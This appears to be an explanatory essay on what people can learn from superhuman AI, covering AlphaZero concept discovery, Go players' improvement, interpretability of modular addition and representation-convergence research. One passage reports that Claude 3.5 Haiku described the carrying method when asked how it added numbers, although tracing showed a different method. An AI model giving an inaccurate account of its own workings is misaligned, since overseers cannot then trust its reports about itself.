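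As AlphaZero got stronger, the threat scores calculated by the chess program Stockfish became easier to predict from AlphaZero's network, then harder again. AlphaZero may have developed a better concept of a threat, or it may have encoded the same concept in a way that a simple probe can't detect. McGrath and colleagues also searched the network for recurring patterns without starting from human concepts, but they could not explain most of those they found in its later layers.

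AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from people's. If a player chooses first move i with probability pᵢ, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

measures how widely the choices are spread, and 2 to the power H is the number of equally popular moves that would give the same spread. For AlphaZero, this number fell during training from 20, which is every legal first move, to about 7. In recorded human games it rose from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. The records mostly leave out beginners, though, which may explain part of the contrast.

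Separate training runs also produced different results. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly favored one reply for Black and the other two strongly favored another. Experts consider the replies about equally good, so the runs may have differed only where the choice hardly matters.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people didn't know. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves, because the stronger version's choice might depend on something it had learned late in training.

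For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of moves and several worse ones. The network encodes every position along these lines as a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers that the researchers studied. They looked for a concept vector v, a list of the same length, that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step t, where z⁺ encodes a position on the preferred line and z⁻ one on a worse line. They reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something. Among the vectors that fitted, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. (In practice this needs some margin, because a v made entirely of zeros would satisfy the formula as written.)

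Suppose a network represented each position with only three numbers, and the preferred line led to (2, 5, 1) while a worse line led to (2, 1, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) scores them 5 and 1, so the reason for the plan might be whatever the middle number measures, perhaps how freely the pieces can move.

Many such vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position, so the researchers tried to teach each one to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that fit the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

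To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues encoded 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's. They extracted the basic patterns in each set and used k patterns from each to approximate the concept vector. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\lVert v - \hat{v}_{\text{human}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v - \hat{v}_{\text{AZ}} \rVert^2$$

The researchers kept a vector only if this score was positive for every k they tried. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. It doesn't show that the idea is new to human players, especially since AlphaZero's own network did the encoding.

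Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but does not say who got which score. Each player solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

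| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker.

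The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test, as the comparison networks did. Without such a group, it is hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players this strong already look for such moves. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce.

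In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre, but AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". He went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

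Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their usual principles more. So if they did learn something, it was closer to a skill one picks up from examples than to a theory one could write down.

### What Go players learned from programs

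In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after programs surpassed people. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and those moves became more likely to be good.

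*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on computers and expert players, reports that decision quality in Go was fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The review also describes a natural comparison group, Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program and did not improve significantly while their peers did. This comparison is better evidence that the program caused the improvement than the timing alone, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

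Players could improve by copying moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, which suggests some copying. But according to Scientific American, Shin's team found that memorised sequences could not fully explain the better decisions. A player who has only memorised a sequence also has to think again once the opponent departs from it.

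Go players copied authorities long before they had superhuman programs. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes an opening move that was popular and had a respectable record, but vanished from professional play after the master Go Seigen criticised it in 1996. Beheim studied the first two moves of more than 118,000 human games, going back to 1600, and found that AI disrupted them only modestly and briefly. He thinks this suggests that people and programs had converged on similar openings, though the first two moves are little evidence of how anyone plays the rest of a game.

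### Familiar answers from unfamiliar methods

A network can also reach a familiar answer in a way that no person would choose. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4. Their network learned to add on a 113-hour clock by using rotations.

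On a 12-hour clock, the method turns each number into an angle of 30 degrees per hour, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and about −0.87 and −0.5 for 210°. It can then combine the angles with two formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b = (0)(-0.87) - (-1)(-0.5) = -0.5$$

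$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a \cos b + \cos a \sin b = (-1)(-0.87) + (0)(-0.5) = 0.87$$

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, the angle for 4. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(120° − 30°c). Candidate 4 scores 1, narrowly ahead of 3 and 5, which each score 0.87.

The network therefore uses several rotations of different sizes and adds up the scores. If each hour is 150° instead of 30°, then 4 again scores 1, but 3 and 5 score −0.87. With both rotations together, 4 scores 2 and no other number scores more than 1.

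The network learned to use trigonometry without being told to. Nanda and colleagues worked out its method by studying its weights, then confirmed their account by removing the rotations the method relied on, which made accuracy collapse. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow their description of it. But the network was tiny and had one simple task, and the researchers already knew the right answers.

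Asking a language model how it works is easier, but the answer may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to read, and traced which features influenced the answer. One path estimated the total as about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

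When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned separately to do them, because getting them right helped it to predict text. People therefore can't rely on a model's own account to learn its method. Tracing the calculation through a readable approximation of the model is more reliable, although the approximation can also miss part of what the model does.

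### Whether able learners come to represent the world alike

Some researchers expect that what machines learn will become less unfamiliar as the machines improve, which would reduce the slow work of figuring out each method by hand. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text develop increasingly similar representations because both kinds of data come from the same world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that visible things are imperfect images of an ideal reality.

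John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, calls a related idea natural abstractions. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise nearly all the information about them that matters far away. Wentworth expects a wide variety of learners to find the same summaries, and many everyday human concepts, such as "tree", to be summaries of this kind. If he is right, people should be able to recognise many of a machine's concepts.

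Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because each arranges its numbers differently. They can compare which things each network treats as similar. In one method, they take a set of n pictures with captions. For each picture i, they find the k pictures that a vision network encodes most similarly, N_A(i), and the k whose captions a language model encodes most similarly, N_B(i). The score is the average overlap:

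$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

A picture scores 0.3 if the two networks agree on three of its ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, because the ten neighbours are drawn from about 1,000 pictures. So the networks agreed far more than they would by chance, but still disagreed about most neighbours.

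Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities at once. If K and L are the two networks' tables of similarities between every pair of items, adjusted to have an average of zero, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

and 1 means that the tables match except for scale.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that larger networks can look more alike merely because of how researchers measure them. Researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and larger networks usually have more layers. If chance scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. To correct for this, Gröger et al. shuffled the items so that they no longer matched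 and measured how high the scores still went.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but remained for shared neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close to each other, but not in how close they placed them.

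Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that correcting the best score over layers can remove the global trend, so the trend may have disappeared because of the method. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Other recent work supports convergence more strongly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) built a system that translates between the internal codes of different text models, without ever showing it the same sentence in two codes. This would hardly be possible unless the codes had a similar overall structure. But text models learn from much the same writing, so they could resemble each other without having found the best way to describe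 the world.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that they are most alike in how they process the input, before they settle on an answer. They are also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, so much of the similarity may come from shared design. Gröger and colleagues found CKA misleading without correction, so these figures are weak evidence that training drives models apart, but they do show that a high score alone isn't evidence of shared knowledge.

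*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from such similarity scores at all, because two models might share a misleading correlation. For example, two hospitals' networks might both rely on chest tubes. The paper suggests also examining what the models can do with their representations.

Convergence will benefit people only if machines converge on something like human ideas. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains and models both approach the same picture of reality, larger and more capable models should match recordings of brain activity more closely. AlphaZero's familiar chess concepts fit the convergence view fairly well, because the network developed them without human examples. The unexplained patterns in its later layers might be ideas people have yet to discover, or only details of how one network chooses moves.

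### Experiments that people understood afterwards

Physicists have had to learn from designs that a computer produced without explanation. Mario Krenn's programs search for arrangements of lasers, crystals and mirrors that produce a given quantum effect. Krenn and Champion (2026) recount in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that the programs have found setups that no physicist had managed to design, and that laboratories have built many of them. In 2017 the researchers studied one of these designs and learned a new way to entangle photons. Entangled particles have linked properties that physicists can't describe separately for each particle. The researchers usually took weeks to understand a design.

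Theseus is a program built to make experiments designed by machines easier for people to understand. Its design draws on a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Theseus presents an experiment as a graph and removes every part the experiment doesn't need. Each point in the graph is a photon's path, and each line is a source that can emit a pair of photons into the two paths it connects.

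Suppose there are four paths, A, B, C and D, and the experiment counts only the cases in which every path contains one photon. If the graph has lines AB, CD, AC and BD, the photons can arrive as AB with CD, or as AC with BD. If one combination gives all four photons one polarisation, the other gives them all the opposite polarisation, and nothing reveals which occurred, the result is an entangled state of four photons. A physicist can see this from the graph, and also that removing any line would leave only one combination and destroy the entanglement.

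Krenn and Champion report that they immediately recognised the structure of one solution from Theseus and could extend it to more complicated kinds of entanglement. This is better evidence of understanding than rebuilding the original experiment would be, because they applied the idea to a problem the program had not solved for them. It also suggests that how a program presents its results can matter as much as the reader's ability.

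### Predictions that nobody can explain

Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle experiment and chemical reaction. They think that it would revolutionise science but that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Programs like AlphaFold are limited oracles of this kind. Kaiser and colleagues describe how scientists respond to them. Some accept the programs as they are and use them to find facts, others try to work out which links between input and output the programs rely on, and a few hope to build programs that produce a theory instead.

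People can know that a prediction is reliable without being able to explain it, as animal breeders did before Mendel. A biologist who has checked a program against hundreds of laboratory results can know that its next prediction is probably right. Without such checks, the biologist has only a guess, even if the program happens to be correct.

The biologist cannot tell where the program will stop working, because nobody can inspect its reasoning to see whether it still applies to an unusual protein. A theory can help because it includes the conditions under which it should hold, though theories also fail where their authors did not expect.

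A machine's solution to a problem people can't solve may not contain new ideas that people can learn, although Krenn and Champion write that it must. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer by starting from the final positions and going backwards. In one of these endings, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, and grandmasters can see no plan behind most of them. People know that the position is won and can check it, but there may be no explanation of the individual moves much shorter than the list of positions itself.
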